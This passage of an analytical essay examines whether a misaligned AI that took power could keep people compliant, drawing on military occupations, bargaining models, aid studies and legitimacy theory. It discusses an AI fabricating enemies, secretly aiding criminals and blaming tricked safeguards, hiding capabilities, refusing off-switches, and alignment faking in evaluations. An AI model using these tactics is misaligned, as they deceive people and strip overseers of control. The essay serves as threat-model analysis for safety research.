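An AI without a suitable enemy could invent one or exaggerate a real one. The Japanese case suggests that belief in a threat can be enough. Edelstein cites evidence that Stalin had already given up on Japan to concentrate on Central and Eastern Europe, so Yoshida may have been grateful for protection from an invasion that would not have happened.

In *AI 2027*, the American AI convinces military leaders that China is using AI to build terrifying weapons. The Chinese AIs give Beijing the same warning about the United States, although the two sides' AIs have already agreed to work together. The generals overcome their reluctance to let weapons operate without human control, and both governments create special zones where AI directs factory construction. Both countries soon have such weapons, so anyone who checks either warning will find evidence for it.

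In the AI Futures Project's scenario, Agent-4 secretly helps hackers, terrorists and criminal gangs, then offers its services to the governments they are attacking. Governments that use it for law enforcement soon see crime fall. When its part in a crime comes out, Agent-4 claims somebody tricked it into ignoring its safeguards. Because the crime and the protection are both real, the deception is harder to detect than a false report about a distant army.

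If an AI ruler controlled the news and the intelligence services, people would have few ways to check its warnings. Local leaders who depended on the ruler would have a reason to repeat those warnings, as South Korea's leaders repeated American warnings about the Soviet Union. The ruler might not need people to believe the warnings for long. In *AI 2027*, about two years pass between the false warnings and the extermination of humanity, though Cotra's forecast implies a dependence period of about ten years.

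Exposure would remove the reason for accepting protection and show people that the ruler had deliberately frightened or endangered them. Groups it had set against each other would discover that the ruler was their common enemy. People would also be slower to believe the next warning, even if a hostile AI really had appeared. If trust in an occupier and belief in its enemies strengthen each other, as Edelstein suggests, they could also collapse together.

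Edelstein gives no example of an occupier caught inventing a threat. The nearest case is Japan after 1947, when the Americans largely dropped their programme of democratic reform, purged communist officials and began to treat the country as a strategic asset in the Cold War. Many Japanese were disillusioned, but the occupation survived, partly because they still feared the Soviet Union. An AI caught exaggerating a real danger might recover in the same way. If it had invented the danger, people would have no fear left to keep them on its side, and it would have to reward them for cooperating or force them to.

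## Could an AI make a believable promise to give power back?

People have less reason to fight a ruler who will soon be gone. Resistance is dangerous, so many people will choose to wait if waiting a few years will bring the same result. Edelstein adds that a believable promise to leave can quieten opponents of an occupation in the occupier's own country. He sorted his 24 cases by how believable the promise was.

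| Promise to withdraw | Success | Mixed | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believable (6 cases) | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Partly believable (6 cases) | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Not believable (12 cases) | 0 | 2 | 10 |

No occupation succeeded without a promise that was at least partly believable. The table probably exaggerates how much the promise mattered, because in six of the seven successes the population also shared an enemy with the occupier. But it does show that a believable promise is hard to make, since all 24 occupiers intended to leave and half of them still couldn't convince the people they ruled.

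An AI would also face the difficulty of having no home to return to. Its data centres would still be among the people it had ruled, so giving power back would mean surrendering control of weapons, power grids and computers while staying within those people's reach.

Edelstein argues that people also want their next government to be independent as well as local. The Americans weakened their promise of self-government in South Korea by backing almost any politician who opposed communism. Under AI rule, an independent government would be one that could switch the AI off or build a different AI. A misaligned AI would have more reason to prevent that than almost anything else people might do with their freedom.

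### Four ways to make the promise believable

Edelstein examines four devices that occupiers have used: a deadline, indirect rule, withdrawal in stages, and sharing the occupation with other powers. He doesn't discuss AI, so the comparisons with an AI ruler are inferences.

An occupier can usually miss its own deadline for leaving, and often the only penalty is embarrassment at home. Between 1882 and 1907 the British government declared nearly 120 times that it intended to leave Egypt, but it did not leave until 1954. Evelyn Baring, who represented Britain there for most of those 25 years, wrote that many officials arrived "with evacuation on the brain" and that all of them had changed their minds.

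A believable deadline creates a different problem, because the occupier's opponents can wait for it to leave. The 1995 Dayton agreement gave the international force in Bosnia twelve months. Jane Sharp, whom Edelstein quotes, reported that the deadline discouraged reconciliation and encouraged the former enemies to prepare for their next battle.

An AI ruler would have no voters to answer to, and it might not mind if its opponents waited. Waiting frustrates an occupier that wants to change a country before it leaves, but an AI might only want people to keep working quietly until robots could replace them. If it took power today and promised to leave in ten years, the promise would fall due around the time Cotra's forecast has it no longer needing people. They would then have little means of enforcing the promise.

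Edelstein finds that indirect rule makes little difference to whether people believe the occupier will leave. Britain governed Egypt through its hereditary ruler, the khedive, but tightened its control after a more nationalist khedive took over in 1892. It also limited higher education to hold back Egyptian nationalism. Smedley Butler, an American marine officer, described an election in Haiti in which the occupiers found 400 people who would vote for their candidate, announced the opening of the polls five minutes beforehand, and closed them when the 400 had voted.

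An AI could easily leave presidents and parliaments in place, so doing so would be weak evidence that it intended to give power back. People would learn more from how it responded when a parliament refused it something it wanted. Letting human governments make decisions would still help people keep the skills needed to run a country. If an AI took every decision for a decade, few people might still have those skills, and even a sincere AI would find it hard to hand power back.

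Edelstein considers withdrawal in stages more promising. The occupier sets no end date, but returns more control as long as the population cooperates. As the Allies moved north through Italy after 1943, they gave Italians control of the south, on condition that the Italians helped to remove fascists and did not resist Allied troops. People further north could see that those who cooperated regained control. In West Germany, the Allies allowed a new state in 1949, three years before the occupation formally ended, but kept significant control of its military and foreign policy. Withdrawal in stages still requires trust on both sides, which is scarce after a war.

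An AI could begin by returning control of schools and hospitals, then courts, then police. Each step would be evidence that it meant to give power back, but the early steps would be weaker evidence, because an AI that planned to rule forever could hand back the schools and lose almost nothing. Returning weapons, data centres and chip factories would be the strongest evidence, but that would probably come last.

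Edelstein's remaining way to make the promise believable is to share the occupation with other powers. One country might want an empire, but a group of countries probably doesn't want to build one together, so people can be more confident that the occupation will end. Of the nine occupations that several powers ran or an international body approved, four succeeded, two were mixed and three failed. Of the other fifteen, only three succeeded. But partners can disagree, as the Allies did over the Rhineland. They were supposed to stay for fifteen years, but the Americans left in 1923 and the last French troops in 1930. A strong power can also ignore its partners and stay.

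Partners could make an AI's promise to give power back believable only if they were strong enough to force it out and wanted people back in charge. Human governments would be too weak after a takeover. Other AIs might be strong enough, but they could gain more by dividing power with the ruling AI than by returning it to people. Copies of the ruling AI wouldn't count as partners if they shared its goals.

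### Why growing power spoils the bargain

Goldstein applies political scientist James Fearon's model of war to AI. In this model, a deal can fail when one side expects to become stronger, because it could later take back whatever it offers now. The declining side therefore has a reason to attack while it still has a chance. Goldstein's examples include Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and, on some historians' account, Germany's fear of a stronger Russia in 1914.

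Goldstein expects this problem to be unusually severe with AI. More data and computing power make AI systems more capable, sometimes in sudden jumps, and AI can help improve AI. A fast shift in power is more dangerous than a slow one because the declining side has less time to find allies or reach an agreement. Goldstein is writing about whether humans and AIs would go to war, but people already under an AI's rule would face a similar choice about whether to revolt.

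Suppose an AI still needs human workers, and one unit of output is at stake each year for eleven years. In a revolt, each side loses 0.1 units, and the winner gets all the output from then on. A revolt this year would succeed with probability 0.4, but the AI is building robots and weapons, so from next year the probability is only 0.05.

A revolt now is worth 4.3 units to people (0.4 × 11 − 0.1) and 6.5 to the AI (0.6 × 11 − 0.1). The total is 10.8, so fighting wastes 0.2 of the 11 units. Both sides would prefer a peaceful split in which people got 4.4 and the AI got 6.6.

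But the AI can't make that offer believable. It can hand over at most one unit this year, so the other 3.4 would have to come later. From next year, the AI could expect to get 9.4 of the remaining ten units by fighting (0.95 × 10 − 0.1), so it would concede at most 0.6 in total after this year. Even if people receive the whole unit this year, peace is worth at most 1.6 to them, compared with 4.3 for a revolt. They therefore revolt, although both sides lose by it. This can happen even if the AI's offer is sincere and neither side lies or miscalculates.

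The result depends on how fast people's chances of a successful revolt decline. If the probability fell only to 0.32 next year and stayed there, the AI would be willing to concede up to 3.3 units later, and a deal would be barely possible. This fits Fearon's later work, which Goldstein cites, on how rational opponents can often reach agreements during a gradual change in power.

The example treats humanity as one player, but a real revolt needs many people to take a personal risk at the same time. They might fail to act even when revolting together would leave them better off. They might also not notice that their chances of success were about to collapse. Goldstein points out that AI abilities are hard to measure, and an AI in this position would have a good reason to hide how quickly its robots were improving.

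An AI could try to make its promise believable by slowing its own growth, or by leaving some essential work to humans so that they kept their bargaining power. Goldstein recommends limits on AI's improvement for a similar reason. But once an AI was in charge, only the AI could impose those limits, and it could lift them later.

Giving people an off-switch would be an even clearer sign of good faith, but the switch would itself give them the power being bargained over. Goldstein compares this with the Golan Heights, the high ground at stake in the 1967 Arab-Israeli war. Whoever held the heights would have a decisive military advantage, so neither side could safely let the other have them. Likewise, an AI that handed over a working off-switch would have to trust people not to use it the next day.

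### What would count as breaking the deal?

A staged withdrawal also requires both sides to agree on what counts as cooperation and what counts as resistance. Goldstein draws on the economist Thomas Schelling's idea of a focal point, a solution that people settle on without discussion because it stands out. For example, if several people will win a prize if they all name the same positive number, they tend to choose 1. Schelling thought enemies limit wars in a similar way. They stop at a coastline or a river, or refrain from using nuclear weapons, because each expects the other to recognise the same limit.

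Goldstein illustrates this with a game in which each side chooses between limited and total war. If both choose limited war, each gets 0.4. If both choose total war, each gets 0.1. If only one chooses limited war, it gets nothing and its opponent gets 0.3. Both sides do best when both choose limited war, but it is the better choice for each only if it expects the other to choose it too.

Many familiar limits on warfare would be missing between people and AIs. An army spares the enemy's civilians partly to protect its own, but an AI may have no civilians or cities, and its data centres may be inside human cities. Tit for tat is difficult when neither side can retaliate in kind.

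This would make a gradual handover fragile. In Italy, everyone could see which side of the front a town was on. An AI ruler, by contrast, might find it hard to tell whether a cut data-centre cable was one person's vandalism or the start of a revolt. People might find it just as hard to tell whether a software update was routine maintenance or an attempt by the AI to retake control of the courts.

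Goldstein suggests creating the missing lines. People could give AIs a territory of their own, such as Antarctica, or keep military AIs clearly separate from civilian ones. Goldstein also borrows the physicist Leo Szilard's idea of publishing a "price list" in advance, which would match each human city with a particular group of AI computers. These proposals are meant to prevent or limit a war, but a ruling AI could use some of them too. If it moved its own computers to one place and left all others alone, people could at least see whether it was staying on its side of the border.

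### Could software bind itself?

There is a good argument that an AI could make firmer promises than any government. When William Gladstone, the British prime minister, ruled out an indefinite occupation of Egypt, he could not bind the governments that came after him. An AI's goals, by contrast, might be fixed, and people might be able to inspect them.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper about the problems very fast AI progress would create, calls this "commitment technology". Two countries could build a treaty into their automated armies in a way each could check. They could also appoint a separate AI to enforce the treaty, and it might keep doing so even if both countries came to regret the agreement. A regime could keep a copy of a loyal AI and replace its workforce with fresh copies, so that loyalty never faded. How long such arrangements would last is a separate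 question.

The paper mainly has people in mind, using AI to bind themselves or each other. A misaligned AI that wanted to reassure its subjects would have to open itself to their inspection. Suppose it announced that it had changed its own goals and would give up power in five years. People would need to know:

- whether it really had this goal, or had only learned to say so;
- whether "giving up power" meant the same to the AI as it did to them;
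- whether the goal would still guide it once it was strong enough to refuse;
- whether the system they had inspected was the one controlling the weapons and power stations, with no different copy elsewhere;
- whether it could change the goal later, or build a successor that lacked it.

Current methods fall well short of this. A modern AI's goals emerge from training instead of being written in by its developers, and Goldstein notes that researchers have relatively little insight into how a system will pursue them. Unfamiliar circumstances can also reveal that a system learned the wrong goal, as happened when researchers moved the coin. A handover of world power would be very unfamiliar, and nobody could rehearse it realistically.

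Testing is also unreliable if the AI knows what the testers want to see. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) describe an experiment in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately produced a misaligned version of the company's Claude model. The model reasoned that it should pretend to be aligned until it had passed all its evaluations. They also cite Greenblatt and colleagues, who found that models may strategically hide their goals and behave well only while being tested. Both studies date from 2024 and neither rules out a better method, but they show why good behaviour in a test isn't enough to support such a large promise.

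Under AI rule, people would also have to check the AI using computers that it controlled. Another AI might be better placed to inspect the ruling AI, as the two systems in *AI 2027* inspect their joint successor. Commitment technology could therefore help AIs trust one another long before it helped people trust an AI.

It might be easier to verify what an AI could do than what it wanted. Inspectors can count robots and check whether a power station still has manual controls. To deter an attack, Salib and Goldstein suggest that people could build a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency, which might hurt an AI badly and people only modestly. If an AI that had taken power left such a system in human hands, people would have strong evidence that it would keep its promise, because they could use the system against it if it didn't. But every future human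 government could also use the system to blackmail the AI.

### Would contracts survive if the AI controlled the courts?

Salib and Goldstein's main proposal relies on law instead of inspection. They want AI systems to have the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm done to them, as companies already do. The proposal is meant for misaligned AI that is roughly as capable as people and has not taken over, and it aims to remove the AI's reason to attempt a takeover.

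They start with a game in which people and AIs can either attack or ignore each other. If neither attacks, each side gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get a third of what they would have had if neither did. A contract not to attack would not help, because the winner would leave no working court to enforce it and perhaps nobody to sue.

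Courts can enforce small contracts, however. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time. In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, and an attack by either ends all future trade. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking. Salib and Goldstein also cite research showing that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today.

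The model omits discounting, the tendency of people, and perhaps AIs, to value later gains less than immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein believe that including it would generally just increase the number of trades needed, but that's true only if the discount is very small. If each trade counts for 0.06 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 5,000. Peace would then depend on very frequent trades or very patient traders.

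The trades also can't have an end that both sides foresee. If an AI knew that it would stop needing people in ten years, it would have no reason to keep its promises in the last year. People would expect this and have less reason to cooperate the year before, and the same reasoning would apply to each earlier year, back to the present.

Salib and Goldstein reply that trade might continue even after AI became better than people at everything. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour may pay an accountant $300 to do her taxes, although she could do them faster herself, because she earns more by spending that time on legal work. An AI short of chips might similarly pay people to maintain its servers. But they accept that this depends on what the AI is short of. People need energy to live, but not AI chips, so an AI short of energy would do better to take theirs and let them starve.

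After a takeover, the AI would be a party to every important contract and would also control the judges. Salib and Goldstein say that nobody can credibly promise not to capture the institutions that enforce contracts, and their proposal isn't designed for a world in which an AI has already captured them. Without independent courts, a ruler's promise is believable only to the extent that the ruler has an interest in keeping it.

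That interest could still be considerable. Salib and Goldstein mention the Portuguese Inquisition, which confiscated the property of Jewish converts to Christianity and used the money to find more victims. Foreign merchants became reluctant to trade with Portuguese ones, since they couldn't recover a loan if the borrower went to prison. If an AI seized its workers' wages, skilled people might similarly stop working hard or hide what they knew. Workers could therefore believe its promise to pay next month's wages as long as it needed next month's work. A promise to give up power is different, because the AI would have to keep it only once and would have no later trade to protect.

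AI rights might be more useful as something people could offer in return. If an AI had seized power because it expected its owners to delete it, a guarantee of safety and property would make stepping down less dangerous, but only if the AI believed the guarantee. Salib and Goldstein expect that if AIs tried to take over and failed, people would unite around the view that sharing the world with them was unsafe, and that legal rights would not stop people from acting on that view. An AI that had succeeded would have little reason to expect more forgiveness, so it might keep power because it didn't trust people's promises either.

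Salib and Goldstein point out that foreign companies and immigrants often have secure contracts and property in countries where they can't vote. Governments rarely tax them so heavily that these rights become worthless, because that would destroy the benefits of trading with them. People under an AI that still needed their work might similarly be able to rely on their wages without any assurance that they would ever govern themselves again.

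## Could prosperity buy acceptance?

Even if nobody believed an AI's promises about the future, it could improve people's lives now. It might cure diseases, end poverty and shorten the working week, and people who disliked its rule might decide they had too much to lose by fighting it. This would happen only if the AI had a reason to provide these benefits and if the benefits made people less likely to resist.

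### How cheap generosity could become

If the economy grows at an annual rate *g*, an amount equal to today's output will be 1/(1 + *g*)^*t* of total output after *t* years. That share falls slowly at 3 per cent growth, roughly what the world is used to, and very quickly at 30 per cent.

| Years from now | Share at 3% growth | Share at 30% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 86% | 27% |
| 10 | 74% | 7% |
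| 20 | 55% | 0.5% |

Output growing at 30 per cent a year doubles in a little under three years, which is slower than the yearly doubling Forethought thinks robots could reach. After 20 years of 30 per cent growth, an AI could give people as much as the whole world produces today using about half a per cent of total output, or twice as much using about 1 per cent.

The gift would take a much larger share of output in the early years. After five years it would still take more than a quarter, which the AI would otherwise use to build robots.

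The arithmetic also treats output as a single quantity, although land doesn't grow with the economy. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) warn that AI systems might outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, so that people struggle to afford necessities even in a very rich economy. An AI that wanted people to live well would have to reserve farmland and electricity for them as well as give them money.

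### Would an AI have a reason to pay?

In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), the economist Mancur Olson offers an explanation of why selfish rulers look after their subjects. He starts with Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s. Feng taxed people heavily, but he also suppressed bandits and defeated the army of a roving bandit called White Wolf. Most people in his territory apparently preferred him to the bandits, although he was stealing from them too.

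Roving bandits take whatever they find, so people have little reason to produce anything. A "stationary bandit" who controls all the theft in one place does better by taking only part of what people make, because they will then make more. He also gains by preventing murder and providing public goods. Olson calls this stake in what people produce an encompassing interest. A ruler who collects a third of all income will keep spending on public goods until the last dollar spent adds three dollars to national income, of which he collects one.

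Olson compares such a ruler to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle. But the same self-interest leads the ruler to raise taxes until any further increase would reduce his revenue. His subjects are better off than under anarchy, but that is a low standard for an AI that had taken over a working economy.

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, applies this reasoning to a misaligned AI that is far more capable than people and gives no weight to their welfare. Suppose it has no rivals and nobody can escape. It can take everything now, worth *S*, after which people produce less and it gets only *s* in each later year. Or it can tax people moderately and get *T* every year. If a gain next year is worth δ times as much to the AI as the same gain now, it prefers to tax when

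δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

For example, if *S* is 10, *s* is 2 and *T* is 6, the AI will tax as long as δ is at least 0.5. Thompson expects a powerful AI to be patient enough, because software with backups has no natural lifespan and most of its existence lies in the future. Even an AI that enslaved people would provide them with food, education and medical care if that increased what it could extract.

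The result depends on human output staying worth taxing. Thompson argues that it would, because the AI could make better use of its own computing power elsewhere, much as Salib and Goldstein's lawyer pays an accountant. If that's wrong, Olson's article supports the opposite conclusion. He argues that hunter-gatherers had little reason to keep slaves because captives produced too little beyond their own subsistence to justify guarding them. An autocrat who expects to lose power soon also gains by confiscating property that is worth more now than the taxes it would yield before he leaves.

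Patience gives an AI a reason not to take everything only while it expects people to remain useful, which may not be long even if it rules forever. If human output in the example became worthless to the AI after ten years, a perfectly patient AI would do best by taxing for nine years and taking everything in the tenth. It would get 64 in total, compared with 60 from taxing throughout.

Thompson also considers a self-sufficient AI, which would have little reason to steal but might cause terrible pollution. He suggests that people could bribe it to stop. But they would need to own something it wanted, and an AI that had already taken over could presumably seize that without their agreement.

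Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about states. They describe a gradual loss of human influence without a sudden takeover, so applying their argument to a misaligned ruler is an inference. Governments have needed their citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gave them a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs people to staff the security services. If AI did the work, generated the tax revenue and kept order, a government could neglect its citizens and lose much less than it would today.

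Their closest existing example is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing its people. Citizens of these states tend to be less involved in politics, and the government can use its wealth to keep the elite and the army loyal. So a ruler that doesn't need most people may still pay the ones it does need. An AI in the dependence period, for example, might pay power station engineers very well and everyone else very little.

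As an AI became more able to pay people, it would therefore have less reason to. If the economy grew by 30 per cent a year, today's output would equal 7 per cent of the total in ten years, which is about when Cotra forecasts that AI will no longer need human workers. After that, people's incomes would depend on the AI caring about them at least slightly or still finding it worthwhile to keep them quiet.

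### When people wanted an occupier's help

Edelstein's cases are the most direct evidence on whether material benefit works. In seven of the 24 occupations he studied, people wanted help with rebuilding, and five of those occupations succeeded. In thirteen others, people didn't need such help, and eleven of those occupations failed.

Edelstein argues that devastation helps an occupier because fewer people stay loyal to their old government once they see it can no longer provide for them, and because the occupation then looks like a necessary evil. The United States won over many Japanese after 1945 but largely failed with Koreans in the same years. Japan was in ruins, whereas Korea had come through the war relatively unscathed and wanted independence after decades of Japanese rule.

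The occupier's generosity may have mattered less than this suggests. Japan paid twice as much towards the occupation as it received in American aid. Edelstein thinks an occupier must provide food and order and refrain from abuse to show that it hasn't come to plunder, but he doesn't think this is enough. He adds that Germany's and Japan's modern economies reduced what their occupiers had to spend.

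If an AI took over peacefully, most of the world would be in Korea's position. People in rich countries would already have houses, hospitals and governments. The AI could still offer things no government had provided, such as a cure for dementia, but Edelstein's cases concern people who had lost almost everything, so they are weak evidence of how people with comfortable lives would respond to improvements. Edelstein also draws an ugly implication for military strategy, that an occupier can improve its prospects by creating the need for its help. A misaligned AI might find people easier to rule after a destructive war, provided enough of its workers survived.

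### Aid and violence in Iraq and the Philippines

Researchers have also studied whether aid reduces violence within a single conflict, where they can compare many districts. Berman, Shapiro and Felter (2011), in *Can Hearts and Minds Be Bought?*, examined American reconstruction spending in Iraq from 2004 to 2008. They start with a model of a government that cares only about reducing violence and its own costs. It has more firepower than the rebels but can't find them without information from residents. Residents share what they know if

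*n* < *g* + *v*,

where *n* is how strongly they favour rebel control, *g* is the value of government services and *v* is the harm they suffer from rebel violence. The government therefore provides services even though it puts no weight on anyone's welfare. This gives a ruler a selfish reason to pay people that has nothing to do with taxing them, and it could apply to an AI that needed informers.

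To test the model, Berman and colleagues compared about 169,000 attacks on Coalition and Iraqi government forces with roughly 30,000 small reconstruction projects, mostly paid for from a fund that let military commanders meet local needs. Commanders spent most where they expected trouble, so districts that received more money also had more attacks. To avoid mistaking this pattern for an effect of the money, the researchers looked at how attacks changed within each of Iraq's 104 districts when spending there changed from one half-year to the next.

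From 2004 to 2006, the spending had no detectable effect on violence. From 2007 onwards, each extra dollar per resident led to 1.59 fewer attacks per 100,000 people over half a year, compared with an average of 58.6 attacks across the whole period. The change coincided with a shift in American tactics. More troops arrived, and many moved out of large bases to patrol on foot and deal with local leaders. By May 2007 they occupied more than 60 small outposts in Baghdad. Projects of $50,000 or less reduced violence almost six times as much per dollar as the programme as a whole, perhaps because officers who knew the area could approve them without asking distant superiors.

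Troops may have produced some of the benefit that the study attributes to spending. The study tried to separate the two effects by using large projects, which needed more protection, as a rough measure of troop presence. With this adjustment, the benefit of small projects barely changed.

In the Philippines, aid increased violence instead. *Aid Under Fire* (Crost, Johnston and Felter, 2014) examines a programme that paid for roads, schools and clinics that poor communities had asked for. Only municipalities below a poverty threshold qualified. Those just below and just above the threshold were much alike, so a difference in violence between them was probably due to the programme. The municipalities that barely qualified suffered many more casualties than those that narrowly missed out, mostly because insurgents attacked while officials were still preparing the projects.

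*Felter*, an article from CISAC, the Stanford security centre where Joseph Felter worked, reports that insurgent attacks rose by 110 to 185 per cent. The researchers estimated that the programme caused 550 to 930 extra casualties across the country over three years. Insurgents apparently feared that successful projects would make the government more popular and weaken their own bargaining position. This gave them a reason to fight early, like the declining side in Fearon's model of war. In an earlier version of the study, Crost and Johnston found that the extra violence lasted only as long as the project.

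### Why control has to come first

The Iraqi and Philippine results are less contradictory than they look, because the effect of aid on violence varies from case to case. For *The impact of development aid on organised violence*, Zürcher (2020) screened more than 11,000 studies and kept 32 that could separate the effect of aid from other causes. Across the 34 distinct cases these studies covered, aid increased violence in 14, had no effect in eight, reduced it in seven, and could either increase or reduce it in five, depending on the circumstances. No type of aid consistently reduced violence.

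Aid makes violence worse in two main ways. Insurgents may sabotage projects that would strengthen the government, or steal or tax the aid and use it to pay for fighting. Aid is most likely to reduce violence if the people distributing it are respected and fair, the project is small, the community is united and the insurgents are too weak to sabotage it. Zürcher's earlier review of 19 studies, *What Do We (Not) Know About Development Aid and Violence?* (2017), also concluded that aid seems to reduce violence only in areas that are already fairly secure.

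A ruler who controls an area can guard a clinic and protect people who use it or give the ruler information. If rebels can burn the clinic down and kill informers, residents may take the benefits and keep quiet. Control and payment therefore work together, and there is little evidence that payment can replace control.

The case count is only a rough guide, since more than half the cases come from Afghanistan and Iraq. *Aid and Conflict at the Sub-National Level* also provides evidence on the other side, finding that World Bank and Chinese projects in Africa reduced lethal conflict on average. But it links the reduction to governments killing fewer civilians, so it isn't clear evidence that aid made people more willing to accept their rulers.

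An AI that had disarmed everyone could protect what it built much better than the Philippine government could. It might also find it easier than an American officer would to learn what each village wanted, and it could spend far more. The Iraqi projects averaged only about $10 per resident every six months, so none of these studies shows what would happen if a ruler doubled everyone's income.

But the AI would be using gifts to secure peace where it already had the upper hand. In the dependence period, its opponents might still be able to reach the power lines and mines it relied on. They would have most reason to attack just as its gifts began to make it popular. The aid studies also count attacks, which a small minority can carry out, so a fall in attacks doesn't show whether everyone else has accepted the ruler.

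### Would people thank an AI for repairing its own damage?

After a violent takeover, the AI would have to rebuild what it had destroyed. People don't always hold the destruction against a ruler, as when the Americans helped rebuild the German and Japanese cities they had bombed. But many Germans and Japanese could blame their own governments for starting and losing the war. After an AI takeover, people might blame the companies and politicians who had built the AI, but that wouldn't necessarily make them grateful to it.

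Evidence from Iraq suggests that people's response to civilian deaths depends on who caused them. *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing* found that Coalition forces received fewer tips after government forces accidentally killed civilians and more after insurgents did. Condra and Shapiro, in *Who Takes the Blame?*, found a similar pattern in attacks, which rose after Coalition forces killed civilians and fell after insurgents did. But attacks didn't fall after insurgents killed civilians in Sunni areas, where the insurgency was most popular. People who already hated an AI ruler might likewise forgive the resistance for deaths they wouldn't forgive the AI for causing.

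Compensation can reduce resistance to an occupier. *Restitution or Retribution* studied American payments to Iraqis whom Coalition forces had detained and then released as innocent. More payments were associated with less insurgent violence, especially in Sunni and mixed areas and where the military had made other reforms to win over the population. The payments seem to have worked best where the insurgency was strong, which is encouraging for a ruler that has harmed people.

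However, the detainees had also been released. An AI that compensated people for a takeover but stayed in power would be more like an army that paid detainees while still holding them.

### Benefits that the ruler can take away

Military payments for harm to civilians are also discretionary. Gilbert's *The Gift of War* points out that no legal norms govern them, although they can relieve hardship in the short term. Under an AI ruler, every benefit might be discretionary in this way, because people would have no independent court in which to demand it.

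This may be an advantage for the ruler. In Berman and colleagues' model, services reduce violence because people lose them if the rebels take control. If people kept every service whoever was in charge, the predicted effect would disappear. American commanders understood this, and in a 2010 survey of 210 officers and officials who managed the same kind of spending in Afghanistan, 61 per cent said they would stop a project if local people gave more support to anti-government groups.

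An AI would therefore have reason to provide benefits that people need continually. It could cut off electricity or a weekly medicine, but it couldn't easily take back a road or a vaccine. Education would be even riskier for the AI to provide. Kulveit and colleagues note that the authoritarian governments of South Korea and Taiwan had to invest in schooling and the rule of law, which helped turn both countries into democracies after two generations. A misaligned AI might prefer to provide benefits that make people comfortable but not more capable.

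Thompson suggests that an AI might instead limit its own power, for instance by capping the tax rate, because people would produce more if they expected to keep the proceeds. That would be a valuable protection, but only until robots could do their work.

Felter told CISAC that an army can only "lease" hearts and minds by making aid projects safe, and that the government then has to win people over. In Iraq, the Americans could hope that Iraqi leaders would eventually do this. An AI that intended to stay would have to keep providing aid, or persuade people that governing well gave it a right to rule. If it kept providing aid until it no longer needed the population, people might by then depend on it for food and medicine they had forgotten how to produce.

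## Could people come to see AI rule as legitimate?

People who obey an AI only because they fear arrest, or because it supplies their medicine, may stop when they no longer fear arrest or the medicine runs out. If they saw its rule as legitimate, they would have a reason to obey that depended on neither.

Governing people would also take fewer resources if they saw AI rule as legitimate. Levi (2019), in *Trustworthy Government and Legitimating Beliefs*, distinguishes three situations. People who consider a government both untrustworthy and illegitimate comply only if it coerces them. If they find it trustworthy, meaning that it keeps its promises, decides fairly and delivers services, they comply as long as they expect it to make everyone else comply too. If they also think it legitimate, they comply without coercion, whether or not others do.

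A simple model of deterrence illustrates how a felt obligation to obey reduces the enforcement a ruler needs. Suppose obeying an order imposes a burden *c* on someone, the penalty for disobeying is *F*, and the ruler catches a share *p* of those who disobey. A selfish person obeys if *pF* ≥ *c*. Someone who also feels an obligation of strength *o* obeys if *pF* + *o* ≥ *c*, so the ruler needs to catch only (*c* − *o*)/*F* of offenders. If *c* is 10 and *F* is 200, the ruler must catch 5 per cent of offenders when people feel no obligation and 1 per cent when *o* is 8. An AI in the dependence period would benefit most from this obligation in skilled work, because a resentful engineer can do a job slightly badly in ways that are hard to detect.

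### Consent or good government?

On one view, legitimacy depends on how a ruler came to power and whether people agreed to it. Levi cites the political theorist David Beetham, who holds that power is legitimate if it follows established rules, rulers and ruled share beliefs that justify those rules, and there is evidence that the ruled consent. An AI that seized power would have broken the rules and acted without consent, and governing well afterwards would not change that.

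A misaligned AI might avoid this problem by taking office legally. In 2025 Albania's government appointed a chatbot called Diella as a minister. Project Liberty's *Who do you trust more* presented the appointment as a sign of how quickly trust in AI was affecting politics. A more capable system could gain one lawful appointment after another while hiding its goals. But people would have consented to a ruler whose goals they misunderstood, and they might withdraw their consent when they found out.

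In practice, people have also been less strict than Beetham about how rulers gain power. William of Normandy took England by force in 1066, but people there no longer reject the state's authority because of it. That change took generations, however, and Cotra forecasts about ten years before an AI stops needing people.

The rival view, which Edelstein holds about occupations, is that people judge rulers by results. Levi, however, thinks a government that offers only services and some security has a very limited form of legitimacy, and arguably none, because people who obey in return for benefits still want the government to punish those who take the benefits and disobey.

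Levi's study of military service shows that a government can have the willing support of one part of its population and lack that of another. In both world wars, English-speaking Canadians volunteered in large numbers while French speakers resisted. French speakers thought the federal government had broken its promises about bilingual education, and that conscription was justified only if Canada itself was invaded. Because they had both complaints, the example doesn't show how much of their resistance came from distrust and how much from seeing conscription as illegitimate.

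### Hechter's case for foreign rulers

The sociologist Michael Hechter has developed the performance view furthest. In the chapter *Alien Rule and Its Discontents* (2013), he defines alien rule as government by people from a different cultural group than the governed, as in colonies, occupations and some multinational states. In *Alien Rule* (2013), he argues that such rule can become legitimate to the degree that it is effective and fair, regardless of how the rulers gained power. Effective rulers provide a growing economy and plenty of public goods that suit the local culture. Fair rulers follow procedural justice, which concerns how they reach and apply decisions rather than who benefits.

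One of Hechter's cases is medieval Genoa, whose leading families fought one another for control of the city. From the end of the twelfth century, the Genoese brought in a foreign magistrate, the podestà, to govern them. He came with his own judges and soldiers, usually stayed for a year, and faced an audit before he left. Since he belonged to none of the families, they had less reason to fear that he would favour a rival. Hechter also considers nineteenth-century China, where foreigners ran the imperial government's customs service and had a reputation for honesty. He finds the same pattern in universities that put an outsider in charge of a quarrelling department.

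The podestà and the customs officers had employers. Genoa could audit and replace the podestà, which gave him a reason to be fair that an AI ruler would lack. These cases are therefore better evidence that people will accept an outsider they have hired than that they will accept one who has conquered them.

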